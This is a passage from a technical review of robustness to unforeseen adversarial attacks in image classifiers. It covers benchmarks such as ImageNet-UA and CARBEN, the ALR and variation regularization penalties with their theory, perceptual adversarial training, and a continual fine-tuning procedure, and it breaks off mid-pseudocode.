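A 2023 revision of the paper by Kang and colleagues, with Maximilian Kaufmann as its first author, introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests unforeseen robustness on larger photographs. It has 19 attack types, 18 of them new. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of a visual effect. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes, and the wood attack overlays rings like those in timber and adjusts their shape.

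The main test uses eight attack types: JPEG, elastic, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel, snow and Gabor noise. The score, UA2, is the model's average accuracy over these eight at medium strength. Defenders may not use any of the eight in training, but they may use the other eleven to tune their methods. MultiRobustBench doesn't separate its attacks this way and only lists the share of them that each model was trained on.

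A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a UA2 of 1.6%. Training on l-infinity attacks raised it to 10.0%, and training on l2 attacks raised it to 13.9%. DINOv2, a large network that learned mostly from unlabelled images, scored highest at about 27%, without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network also trained without attacks, scored 19.2% even though l-infinity attacks reduced its accuracy to zero, so resisting the attacks in this test does not require high l-infinity accuracy.

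The two benchmarks give opposite results on network size. On ImageNet-UA, larger networks did better, with ConvNeXt-V2 models of 29, 89 and 198 million parameters scoring 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1%. Dai and colleagues found an advantage for small networks, but they compared ResNets adversarially trained on far smaller images, whereas the ConvNeXt-V2 models had ordinary training. A plausible explanation is that size helps general visual ability but also makes it easier to overfit to a particular attack. Neither experiment tests this, and the result from Dai and colleagues is not a sound basis for choosing a small network in other settings.

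UA2 is an average, so it can hide severe weaknesses against individual attacks. A ConvNeXt trained against l-infinity attacks scored 22.3% overall but only 2.5% under the kaleidoscope attack, which covers the image with coloured polygons. Kang and colleagues publish the accuracy for each attack beside the average, and a defender should read those figures before the average.

### CARBEN and combined attacks

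Neither benchmark lets an attacker combine several types on one image. In *CARBEN*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) offer a leaderboard for such combined attacks. It uses their composed attack, which searches for the most damaging order of up to six changes, such as l-infinity noise, hue shifts and rotation. A companion website lets users reorder the changes and see how a model's prediction responds.

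They ranked the ten best l-infinity models on RobustBench twice, once using AutoAttack and once using their own attacks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and one near 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 with all six changes and 0.16 without the l-infinity noise. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, especially when they are all near the top of one leaderboard, but the result gives no reason to trust an l-infinity ranking as a guide to combined attacks.

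Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's individual changes are too weak. Rotating a whole image or shifting its hue gives an attacker far less freedom than StAdv or ReColor, and CARBEN uses only one strength of each change. The objection is fair, but it applies to the individual changes, not to CARBEN's search over sequences of them. The best test would combine that search with stronger attacks such as StAdv and ReColor, though it would take a lot of computation.

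### What newer benchmarks add

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Its attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, rather than using a fixed strength. This gives a complete curve of accuracy against attack strength, much as MultiRobustBench's binary search does.

The curves of different models often cross, so a ranking at one attack strength may not hold at another. Varying the l2 strength on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of the 20 defences by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under l-infinity attacks. Each model's score is the area under its curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the pool's best model for that image. Using the pool as the reference avoids training hundreds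 of specialist models, but a model's score can fall when someone adds a better model to the pool.

Their benchmark covers l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, as well as l0 attacks, which limit how many values change. It has no spatial or colour attacks, so it can't reveal the weakness that matters most to the company. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) also leaves these out, reporting 18.23% union accuracy for a new defence on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, against only l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks.

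*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a testing toolkit that includes both distance-bounded and spatial attacks, but its main experiment covers only the distance-bounded ones. For ten l-infinity models from RobustBench, accuracy under the worst of the three distance bounds was on average 23.5 points lower than under l-infinity alone. Accuracy was usually lowest under l1. The paper is by one independent researcher and deserves less weight than the larger benchmarks, but its results agree with theirs. Talluri reuses the names competitiveness ratio and stability constant for different formulas. In *Auto-ART*, the ratio is a model's mean accuracy divided by its own best accuracy, so a uniformly weak model would score close to 1.

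The benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Images | Attacks | Strengths | Main gap for a defender who updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRobustBench | CIFAR-10 | 9 types, including spatial and colour | 20 | no combinations |
| ImageNet-UA | ImageNet, with a CIFAR-10 version | 8 core types, 11 for tuning | 3 | main score is an average |
| *CARBEN* | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | sequences of up to 6 types | 1 | weak individual changes |
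| Scionis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | l0, l1, l2, l-infinity | full curve | no spatial or colour attacks |

None of the four measures the updating itself.

### A testing routine for the company

The company can build a reasonable test from parts of all four. It should begin by giving every attack type one of three roles. After the spatial attack appears, the assignment might be:

| Role | Attack types | Permitted use |
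|---|---|---|
| Known | l2, StAdv | training, tuning and testing |
| Tuning | l-infinity, JPEG | choosing settings, never training |
| Held out | elastic, ReColor, snow | final tests only |

The held-out attacks should include a close relative of a known attack and some that are quite different. Here, elastic attacks move pixels, as StAdv does, while ReColor and snow resemble neither StAdv nor l2 attacks. If the updated model resists elastic attacks but fails under snow, it has learned to handle moved pixels and little else. Holding out only close relatives would make the model seem robust to any new attack.

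Nobody should use the held-out results to choose between versions of the model. If a team trains ten versions and keeps the one that does best under snow, snow has become a tuning attack. If the company fine-tunes on a held-out type, that type moves to the known list and the company needs a new one to replace it. ImageNet-UA's 19 attack types are a useful source of replacements, and Kang and colleagues also provide a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark for tests that need less compute.

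For each attack type, the company should fix one official strength at which the correct label is still obvious to a person, and judge the model against the company's tolerances at that strength. It should also test perhaps five other strengths, from about a quarter to twice the official one. These results won't count towards the tolerances, but they show whether accuracy collapses just above the strength used in training. An attack that finds the smallest successful change to an image can measure accuracy at all these strengths with one search per image.

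The report on each version should contain:

- clean accuracy, and accuracy under every attack type at its official strength;
- union accuracy over the known attacks, for comparison with δ_known;
- the lowest accuracy under any held-out attack, as a rough guide to δ_unknown;
- for each weak result, the accuracy of a specialist with the same architecture.

The company can use the specialist's score to judge how much an update might help. If the model scores 5% and the specialist scores 50%, an update could improve the model a lot. If the specialist scores only 10%, fine-tuning is unlikely to help and the company may need a different defence.

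Any report of union accuracy should state how it was calculated and which attacks it includes, because usage varies. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, defines "union robustness" as the average of a model's l2 and l-infinity accuracies. The company should therefore save the results for each image, not only the totals. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy, by definition, can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, so a published figure can be checked quickly against that limit.

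Full tests are too slow to run after every training session, so for daily work the company can use a fixed sample of 1,000 test images, as Scionis and colleagues did. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error on this sample is about three percentage points either way, so a one-point difference between two versions is too small to be meaningful. Before releasing an update, the company should run the whole test set with the strongest attack searches it can run, and add a few combined attacks, such as a spatial shift followed by l2 noise.

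The company can also test its update procedure by rehearsing it. It starts with the original l2-trained model, introduces StAdv and then ReColor, and updates the model after each. It then goes back to the original model and repeats the process with ReColor first. At every step, it runs the same tests and records how many hours it took after the attack's discovery to produce a model that meets both the clean-error limit and δ_known. A procedure that takes 30 hours in one order and 60 in the other doesn't satisfy a two-day grace period. If the company uses these rehearsals to choose a model or procedure, it can no longer use ReColor as a held-out attack to evaluate that choice.

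## Training the first model so that it can be updated

The first model has to meet δ_unknown until an update is ready, and it is also the starting point for that update. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps over a few epochs, so an updated model keeps many of the first model's strengths and weaknesses.

A company can prepare the first model without knowing which attack comes next, either by adding a penalty that discourages the network from reacting strongly to altered images or by training on a very broad attack type. Dai and colleagues used such a penalty in 2025.

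### The setup of the 2025 experiments

Dai and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a large and unusually wide network, on the two CIFAR datasets and the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNette. The experiments cover twelve attack types:

- l2 and l-infinity, with their usual limits, except that the l2 limit is 1 on ImageNette;
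- StAdv and ReColor, with their original limits of 0.05 and 0.06;
- the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, at medium strength.

Initial training lasts 100 epochs and uses one attack type, with ten search steps per image. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold both halfway and three-quarters of the way through. Each later update normally lasts 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. In both stages, Dai and colleagues keep the weights from the epoch that did best against the known attacks.

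In the main sequence, the defender starts with l2 and then learns of StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor. A second sequence starts with l-infinity, followed by StAdv, ReColor and l2. The main tests use the full AutoAttack for l2 and l-infinity, and 20 search steps for StAdv and ReColor. To save time, the experiments that vary one setting at a time use only two of AutoAttack's four searches.

### A penalty on how far the logits move

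Adversarial l2 regularization, or ALR, adds a second term to the adversarial training loss. For each training image, the program searches the allowed set T(x) for the altered image whose logits are furthest from those of the original. The penalty is the average of these distances over the m images:

$$R_{\text{ALR}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in T(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x_i)\|_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of logits for image x. The full training loss is the adversarial loss plus λ times the penalty, where the defender chooses λ. The "l2" in the name refers to the distance between logits, and the penalty works with any attack type, including spatial ones.

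Suppose a network gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The altered image that moves the logits furthest gives (2, 2.5, 0), so the network now predicts the second class. The logits change by −2, 1.5 and 0, a distance of √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. With λ at 0.5, the penalty adds 1.25 to the loss for this image.

The penalty does not depend on the label. An alteration that moved the logits to (6, 2.5, 0) would add the same 1.25, even though it would make the network more confident in the correct class. ALR therefore encourages consistent outputs, whereas the ordinary adversarial loss encourages correct ones.

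The search for the penalty maximises logit distance, so it is separate from the search that produces the training image. Dai and colleagues limit this search to a single step to save time, so the penalty usually underestimates the true maximum. ALR closely resembles TRADES, which also penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered images. TRADES measures the difference between class probabilities using KL divergence, whereas ALR uses the Euclidean distance between logits.

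### The starting models

The table compares adversarial training alone with adversarial training plus ALR. Each pair of figures gives the result without ALR first. Union accuracy covers l2, l-infinity, StAdv and ReColor.

| Dataset | First attack | Clean accuracy | First-attack accuracy | StAdv accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 91.17 → 89.43 | 69.70 → 69.84 | 2.08 → 48.23 | 1.24 → 31.27 |
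| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 85.93 → 83.18 | 51.44 → 51.49 | 14.87 → 34.78 | 11.90 → 29.87 |
| ImageNette | l2 | 90.22 → 89.76 | 83.95 → 84.41 | 10.65 → 28.23 | 3.16 → 18.01 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 82.52 → 81.52 | 56.94 → 59.62 | 61.32 → 60.51 | 50.32 → 52.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 67.75 → 63.53 | 41.65 → 42.88 | 4.21 → 6.16 | 2.34 → 4.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 60.95 → 55.36 | 27.61 → 28.01 | 9.92 → 11.25 | 7.45 → 8.62 |

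The network in the first row, with λ at 1, never trained on a spatial attack, yet it classified nearly half of the StAdv images correctly and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. In the earlier example, the company allowed 70% error during the grace period. This network's union error was 68.7%, so it would have met that limit even if StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor attacks had all appeared on the same day.

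The benefit depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, ALR lowered clean accuracy by four to six points and raised union accuracy by two points or less. On ImageNette, l-infinity training alone already gave 61% accuracy under StAdv, which left little room for ALR to improve it. A company therefore can't assume the CIFAR-10 result will hold for its own images without testing.

The penalty also makes initial training slower. Dai and colleagues describe the extra time as small, which is fair for most of their updates but not for the first stage. In their main results, the l2-trained CIFAR-10 network takes 8.7 hours to train without ALR and 17.2 with it. An appendix lists 8.4 and 11.2 hours for networks with the same accuracies. The company can accept the slower training because it trains the first model before deployment, when no grace period is running.

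Dai and colleagues also applied the penalty to the features, which are the inputs to the network's final layer. With λ at 5, clean accuracy was 83.7%, StAdv accuracy 26.6% and union accuracy 20.2%. All three were lower than with the penalty on the logits, although a different λ might have narrowed the difference.

One experiment tested whether a better first model leads to a better update by fine-tuning ImageNette networks on a second attack, without any penalty at that stage. For most pairs of attacks, the networks initially trained with ALR ended with higher union accuracy.

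### Variation regularization

ALR is a close relative of an older penalty. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proposed variation regularization, or VR, which uses the largest distance between the logits of any two altered versions of the same image:

$$R_{\text{VR}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x', x'' \in T(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2$$

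VR is always between one and two times ALR. It is at least ALR because the original image belongs to the allowed set and can be one of the two versions. The upper limit follows from the triangle inequality, since the logits of each altered image are no farther from the original's than the maximum distance that ALR uses, and the logits of any two altered images are therefore at most twice that distance apart.

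In the worked example, the two altered images whose logits moved furthest had logits of (2, 2.5, 0) and (6, 2.5, 0). Each is 2.5 from the original image's logits, and they are 4 apart. If no other pair is further apart, VR is 4, or 1.6 times ALR. The ratio reaches 2 when an attack can push the logits equally far in opposite directions.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues tested VR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained on l2 attacks. VR raised accuracy on the union of l2 and StAdv attacks from 0.76% to 34.40% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.21%. Clean accuracy fell more with l-infinity training. On a WideResNet-28-10, VR raised accuracy on the union of all the attacks tested from 1.10% to 14.72% but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, to 72.73%. Dai and colleagues suggest that VR smooths the boundary between classes so much that the network can no longer fit some images well.

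### Noise penalties

Random noise can replace the search with less computation. The program adds noise to each training image and penalises the distance between the logits of the noisy and original images. Uniform regularization (UR) draws the noise evenly from the range −σ to σ, and Gaussian regularization (GR) draws it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Dai and colleagues set σ to 2 for UR and 0.2 for GR. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise between −2 and 2 would obscure the image, so anyone reusing the UR setting should check its scale in the published code.

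### The theorem behind ALR

A theorem about one model and two attacks partly supports these penalties. For an image x, let r₁(x) be the furthest that attack 1 can move the logits from their original position, and let r₂(x) be the same distance for attack 2. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues call an attack's average distance over images its radius. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's expected losses under attacks 1 and 2, with L₁ the larger.

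The theorem makes two assumptions about the loss. It must lie between 0 and M₂, and it must be M₁-Lipschitz, which means that moving the logits by some distance changes the loss by at most M₁ times that distance. Then, for n images drawn independently, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i) + r_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

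The proof has three steps.

1. Measure the difference between the two losses on each of the n images and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. This produces the last term.
2. On each image, the two attacks produce two altered versions. Because the loss is Lipschitz, the difference between their losses is at most M₁ times the distance between their logits.
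3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from the first version to the original plus the distance from the original to the second. These two distances can't exceed r₁ and r₂.

With a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and ρ at 0.05, the last term is about 0.014. The proof contains a small error in its use of Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the averaged values. The proof uses a range of 1, but the difference between two such losses can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Correcting this doubles the term to about 0.027, which makes little practical difference.

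The mistake probably comes from the theorem's source, *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022), which compares a model's loss under one attack with its loss on unaltered images. That difference is never negative, so a range of 1 is correct there.

Dai and colleagues also prove that the same bound, with the original last term, applies to the difference between union loss and clean loss. This result is closer to what a defender needs because it covers an attacker who uses whichever of the two attacks works better on each image.

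### Limits of the theorem

If the company trains on l2 attacks, the ALR penalty directly lowers only r₁, the radius of the known attack. The bound also contains r₂, the radius of an attack that nobody has discovered yet. The theorem does not rule out a network that is stable under l2 changes but highly unstable under spatial shifts.

The 2022 paper deals with this problem by assuming that an "expansion function" exists, which converts a network's variation under the known attack into a limit on its variation under the new one. Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for a class of linear models under distance-bounded attacks. For neural networks, they have only measurements. They saved 315 versions of ResNet-18 networks for each of two training attacks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the results. Those measurements covered only l2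 and l-infinity attacks, so the large gains on StAdv are an experimental finding that neither theorem explains.

The gap between two losses can be small even when both losses are large. A classifier that returns the same logits for every image has a radius of zero and the same loss under every attack, but it is useless. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten also cuts every radius tenfold without changing its decisions. The ordinary part of the training loss discourages both shortcuts because it is lower for confident, correct answers. If λ is too large, though, the network can lower its total loss by making less confident predictions on every image.

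The bound compares two attacks on the same model. Fine-tuning replaces that model with another, and the theorem doesn't limit how much lower the second model's l2 accuracy can be than the first's. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a theory of successive models to future work.

The two usual losses also fit the assumptions badly. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, is bounded but not Lipschitz, because a tiny change in the logits can flip the label. Nern and colleagues show that cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the logits, with a constant of 2, but it has no upper limit in general. It is bounded for any particular network because pixel values are limited, but M₂ may be large. If M₂ were 20, the last term would be 0.27 instead of 0.014, even before the correction. Capping cross-entropy would satisfy both assumptions, but the theorem would then bound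 the capped loss rather than accuracy.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the images. Training images don't meet this requirement because the network's weights depend on them. The company can apply the theorem to held-out images, but a small penalty during training doesn't guarantee small radii on held-out images.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound can be too loose to predict much. In the worked example, if both attacks had a radius of 2.5 and M₁ were 2, the bound would allow a difference of 10 in cross-entropy. A classifier that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. Nern and colleagues checked their original one-attack bound on six combinations of datasets. It held for all six, but was roughly 12 to 55 times the measured value.

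The theorem is therefore best read as a reason to try ALR, and some evidence supports the intuition behind it. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned l2-trained networks on StAdv, the difference between union and clean loss grew along with the logit distances, and both were smaller with ALR or UR. This does not show that a small radius on one attack produces a small radius on another.

### Results under twelve attacks

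A separate experiment measured how well each penalty prepares a CIFAR-10 network for a wider range of attacks. Each network trained on l2 or l-infinity attacks alone and was then tested against all twelve attack types. All figures are percentages.

| First attack | Penalty | Clean | First attack accuracy | StAdv | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | none | 91.08 | 70.02 | 0.79 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
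| l2 | VR, λ = 0.2 | 89.99 | 70.38 | 13.41 | 48.94 | 5.40 |
| l2 | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 17.44 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| l2 | UR, λ = 5 | 88.34 | 66.66 | 26.22 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| l2 | GR, λ = 0.5 | 86.89 | 68.19 | 16.54 | 49.33 | 4.18 |
| l-infinity | none | 85.53 | 50.98 | 6.34 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
| l-infinity | VR, λ = 0.2 | 82.58 | 51.53 | 18.98 | 50.50 | 5.08 |
| l-infinity | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 83.18 | 51.47 | 19.50 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
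| l-infinity | UR, λ = 5 | 78.04 | 40.59 | 42.25 | 51.63 | 8.36 |
| l-infinity | GR, λ = 0.5 | 80.65 | 46.12 | 34.57 | 52.06 | 6.28 |

Every penalty raised average and union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. ALR and VR lowered clean accuracy by one to three points and kept accuracy under the first attack steady. Uniform noise (UR) gave the highest union accuracy in both groups, but with l-infinity training it lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and accuracy under the l-infinity attack by more than 10. A company that has already promised its users l-infinity robustness would see that loss as soon as it deployed the model. UR is more attractive when the known attack is l2, where it lowered each measure by less than four points, though it also has drawbacks during fine-tuning.

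ALR and VR performed almost equally well, which is unsurprising because they are closely related. The test slightly favours ALR, because the VR term at λ = 0.2 can be no larger than the ALR term at λ = 0.4.

With l2 training, ALR raised accuracy under StAdv and ReColor attacks by 17 points each, which accounts for about 60% of the gain in average accuracy. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points under pixel attacks but fell slightly under Gabor noise, glitch and kaleidoscope attacks. The size of the StAdv gain is uncertain, because an l-infinity network with ALR that appears in both tables has a StAdv accuracy of 34.78% in one and 19.50% in the other.

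Union accuracy stayed below 10% for every network, so none did better than random guessing against an attacker who could choose any of the twelve attack types for each image. A penalty can help the model withstand one or two new attacks, but the company will still need to update it.

The strength of the penalty, λ, matters a great deal. For the l2-trained network with ALR, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.5 increased accuracy against StAdv from 2.3% to 4.3% to 17.4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The company can use its tuning attacks to choose λ.

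Other first attacks gave less regular results. Networks trained only on elastic attacks had a StAdv accuracy of 7.5% without ALR, 51.4% with λ at 0.1, 17.6% at 0.2 and 40.1% at 0.5. These jumps suggest that individual results depend heavily on chance, so a company should train several networks at each setting before choosing one.

When StAdv was the first attack, ALR barely helped. Accuracy stayed near 5% under l2 attacks and near zero under l-infinity attacks at every λ. A uniform noise penalty with λ = 2 raised l2 accuracy from 5.5% to 38.4%, but lowered clean accuracy by four points. This makes sense because StAdv searches only among images with displaced pixels, so ALR never penalises the network for reacting to changed pixel values, whereas noise changes those values directly. A noise penalty may be most useful when it covers a kind of change that the first attack leaves out.

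### Perceptual adversarial training

The alternative is to train on an attack type broad enough to contain most of the others. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), introduced by Laidlaw and colleagues, keeps the ordinary min-max objective and lets the attacker use any image within a set LPIPS distance of the original.

The reason for using LPIPS is that one moderate limit can cover StAdv, ReColor, JPEG and two distance-bounded attacks. All five had similar LPIPS distances, but their l2 and l-infinity distances varied so much that a limit large enough to include every attack would ruin training.

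Running the full LPA attack on every training image would take too long, so PAT uses a faster version that doesn't tune the weight of the distance penalty and skips the final projection. Some of the resulting images exceed the distance limit, which would be unacceptable in a test but does little harm in training. Self-bounded PAT computes the LPIPS distance with the network being trained, so the distance measure changes as the network learns. The other version of PAT uses a separate, fixed AlexNet.

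In 2022, Dai and colleagues combined perceptual adversarial training (PAT) with variation regularization (VR). The table gives results from both papers for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The tests allowed l2 perturbations of up to 1, twice the usual limit.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
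| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet, limit 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |
| PAT, AlexNet, limit 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet, limit 0.5, with VR | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 |

PAT with the AlexNet distance had higher union accuracy than a network trained on all four attacks, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that PAT took a quarter of the time to train. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, self-bounded PAT reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for l2 training.

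However, with an LPIPS limit of 1, this broader training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and accuracy under l2 attacks by 14 points compared with l2 training. Combining VR with half that limit (last row) was a better compromise, because it kept most of the union accuracy and restored nearly all the lost clean accuracy.

PAT also does not make a network robust to every change a person would miss. The full LPA attack reduced the AlexNet version to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the self-bounded version to 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Adding VR raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 30.8%.

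None of the 2025 experiments used an LPIPS-based attack as the first attack, so they don't show how well a PAT network responds to fine-tuning. Comparing PAT directly with ALR is also difficult because the papers use different networks and l2 limits. A company that plans to update its classifier could train one network with each method and rehearse the same updates on both.

### Newer methods

Some recent papers claim that their defences handle unforeseen changes, but test them on something easier than a new attack type. *Generalist++* was more accurate than competing defences on blur, brightness changes and other image corruptions absent from its training. These corruptions don't adapt to the network, whereas an attacker searches for a change that fools it, so the result is little evidence of robustness to δ_unknown.

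Purification instead uses a separate program to try to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarial training, including PAT, protects mainly against the attacks used in training, and that purification carries over better to other distance bounds. But when only the search method changed, between two l-infinity searches, the paper found that adversarially trained networks held up more consistently than earlier purifiers.

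A company could put a purifier in front of its existing classifier without retraining, which makes it an appealing stopgap during the grace period. Testing a purifier is harder, because many use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image, and both make standard attacks unreliable. The company would need to test the whole system, including the purifier, with attacks built for it before relying on the extra protection.

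## Fine-tuning the model on a newly discovered attack

When the paper on spatial attacks appears on day 10, the company has two days to bring its deployed model within δ_known. In continual robust training (CRT), Dai and colleagues train the deployed weights for a few more epochs on both the earlier attacks and the new one. When another attack is discovered, they repeat this from the resulting weights.

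### The update step by step

1. Write the new attack as a set T(x) of allowed changes, at a strength where people still see the correct label.
2. Program a search for the image in T(x) with the highest loss.
3. Add the attack to the knowledge set.
4. Choose a rule for deciding which known attacks to use on each batch.
5. Fine-tune the deployed weights, saving a copy (a checkpoint) after every epoch.
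6. Pick the checkpoint that does best against all the known attacks.
7. Test it against the tolerances, and deploy it if it passes.

For StAdv, the program has to compute how the loss changes with each pixel's displacement. Before training on the attack, the company should have people label a few dozen of the attacked images. If their labels often differ from the original ones, the attack is too strong, and training on it would teach the network wrong answers.

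Dai and colleagues used these settings for their updates:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length | 10 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
| Search for training images | 10 steps |
| Step size | 0.075 for l2 on CIFAR-10, 2/255 for l-infinity, one eighth of the strength for other types |
| Search for the ALR penalty | 1 step |
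| Weight of the penalty, λ | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning uses a learning rate one hundredth of the rate at the start of initial training, which keeps the weights fairly close to those of the deployed model. For StAdv, the search takes ten steps, each an eighth of the strength limit. Together they total 1.25 times the limit, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed set from the original image.

### Which known attacks to use

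The choice in step 4 affects how much computation the update takes and what kind of robustness it produces. Let n be the number of known attacks, and let ℓ_P be the loss on the altered image that attack P finds for a training image. The last two columns give the number of gradient computations per batch, assuming ten-step searches and no penalty.

| Rule | Loss for one image | Cost with n attacks | Cost with 4 |
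|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | $\ell_{\text{new}}$ | 11 | 11 |
| Average (AVG) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_P \ell_P$ | 11n | 44 |
| Worst (MAX) | $\max_P \ell_P$ | 10n + 1 | 41 |
| Random draw | $\ell_P$, with P drawn at probability $1/n$ | 11 | 11 |
| Draw by error | $\ell_P$, with P drawn at probability $e_P / \sum_Q e_Q$ | 11 | 11 |

In the last row, e_P is the running error of attack P, the share of recent training images on which the attack fooled the network.

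AVG and MAX, from Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 paper, both run every attack on every image. For a photograph of a ship, AVG trains on both the l2 and StAdv versions, while MAX trains only on the one with the higher loss. MAX therefore trains directly on union loss, the quantity that δ_known limits. The two drawing rules run a single attack on the whole batch and rely on later batches to cover the others.

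Measured times agree fairly well with these counts. On CIFAR-10, a ten-epoch MAX update took Dai and colleagues 4.0 hours with two known attacks, 5.6 with three and 8.5 with four. Drawing by error took 2.3 to 2.4 hours in all three cases. Training on StAdv alone took 2.8 hours, longer than drawing between StAdv and l2, probably because an l2 search runs faster than a StAdv search.

Any of these updates fits easily into two days, so a company with a small classifier can choose its rule based on accuracy alone. Training time becomes important with larger images, more attacks or a shorter grace period.

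### Drawing attacks in proportion to their error

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, introduced sampling between l1 and l-infinity attacks according to the model's error on each. Dai and colleagues extended this method to any list of attacks. The reasoning is that the attack the model resists least largely determines union accuracy, so most of the training should use that attack.

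The l2-trained network starts with errors of about 0.30 under l2 attacks and 0.98 under StAdv. The probability of drawing StAdv for the next batch is

$$\frac{0.98}{0.30 + 0.98} \approx 0.77$$

As the network learns to resist StAdv, the share moves towards one half. The first row below uses the real starting errors, and the other rows use invented ones.

| l2 error | StAdv error | Share of batches using StAdv |
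|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 77% |
| 0.36 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 0.42 | 0.46 | 52% |

If the model starts to forget l2 attacks during the update, its l2 error rises and the rule automatically gives those attacks more batches. The split starts out more even if the first model was trained with ALR, because that model's StAdv error is only 0.52, so StAdv gets 63% of the batches.

Tracking the running errors requires no extra attacks because the program calculates them from batches it has already attacked. Croce and Hein reset them at every epoch so that old results don't carry over. The company still needs starting values, which it can get by running each attack on one batch. It should also decide whether to average error rates or losses. Croce and Hein use the error rate, as do Dai and colleagues in their conference slides, but the 2025 paper describes using robust loss. Cross-entropy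 loss has no upper limit, so using it could give an even larger share to an attack that the model handles badly.

The rule can't distinguish an attack the network hasn't learned yet from one that no network resists well. If even a specialist has 80% error under a strong elastic attack, and l2 error is 30%, at least 73% of the batches will keep going to the elastic attack. The company could instead base the draw on the gap between the network's error and the specialist's error on each attack, but it would have to test that change itself.

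The evidence that weighting by error helps is also weak. Croce and Hein compared it with choosing l1 or l-infinity attacks with equal probability in three-epoch updates. For a network initially robust to l-infinity attacks, union accuracy was 42.2% with both methods. Weighting raised union accuracy from 38.9% to 39.4% for a network initially robust to l2 attacks and from 39.6% to 40.3% for one initially robust to l1 attacks, but these gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Weighting might help more when the network initially has 98% error on the new attack, but the 2025 experiments don't test this because they don't include fine-tuning with equal probabilities.

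### Adding ALR to each batch

ALR, the penalty on how far an attack can move the logits, applies during updates as well as in initial training. To limit the cost, Dai and colleagues compute it only for the attack drawn for the current batch. One update looks like this:

```
known = [l2, StAdv]
err   = error of the deployed model under each known attack

repeat for 10 epochs:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:

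        # draw one attack, in proportion to its running error
        a = draw from known with probability err[a] / sum(err)

        # ten steps: look for the highest classification loss
        x_adv = search(a, x, goal = loss(h(x'), y), steps = 10)

        # one step: look for the largest movement of the logits
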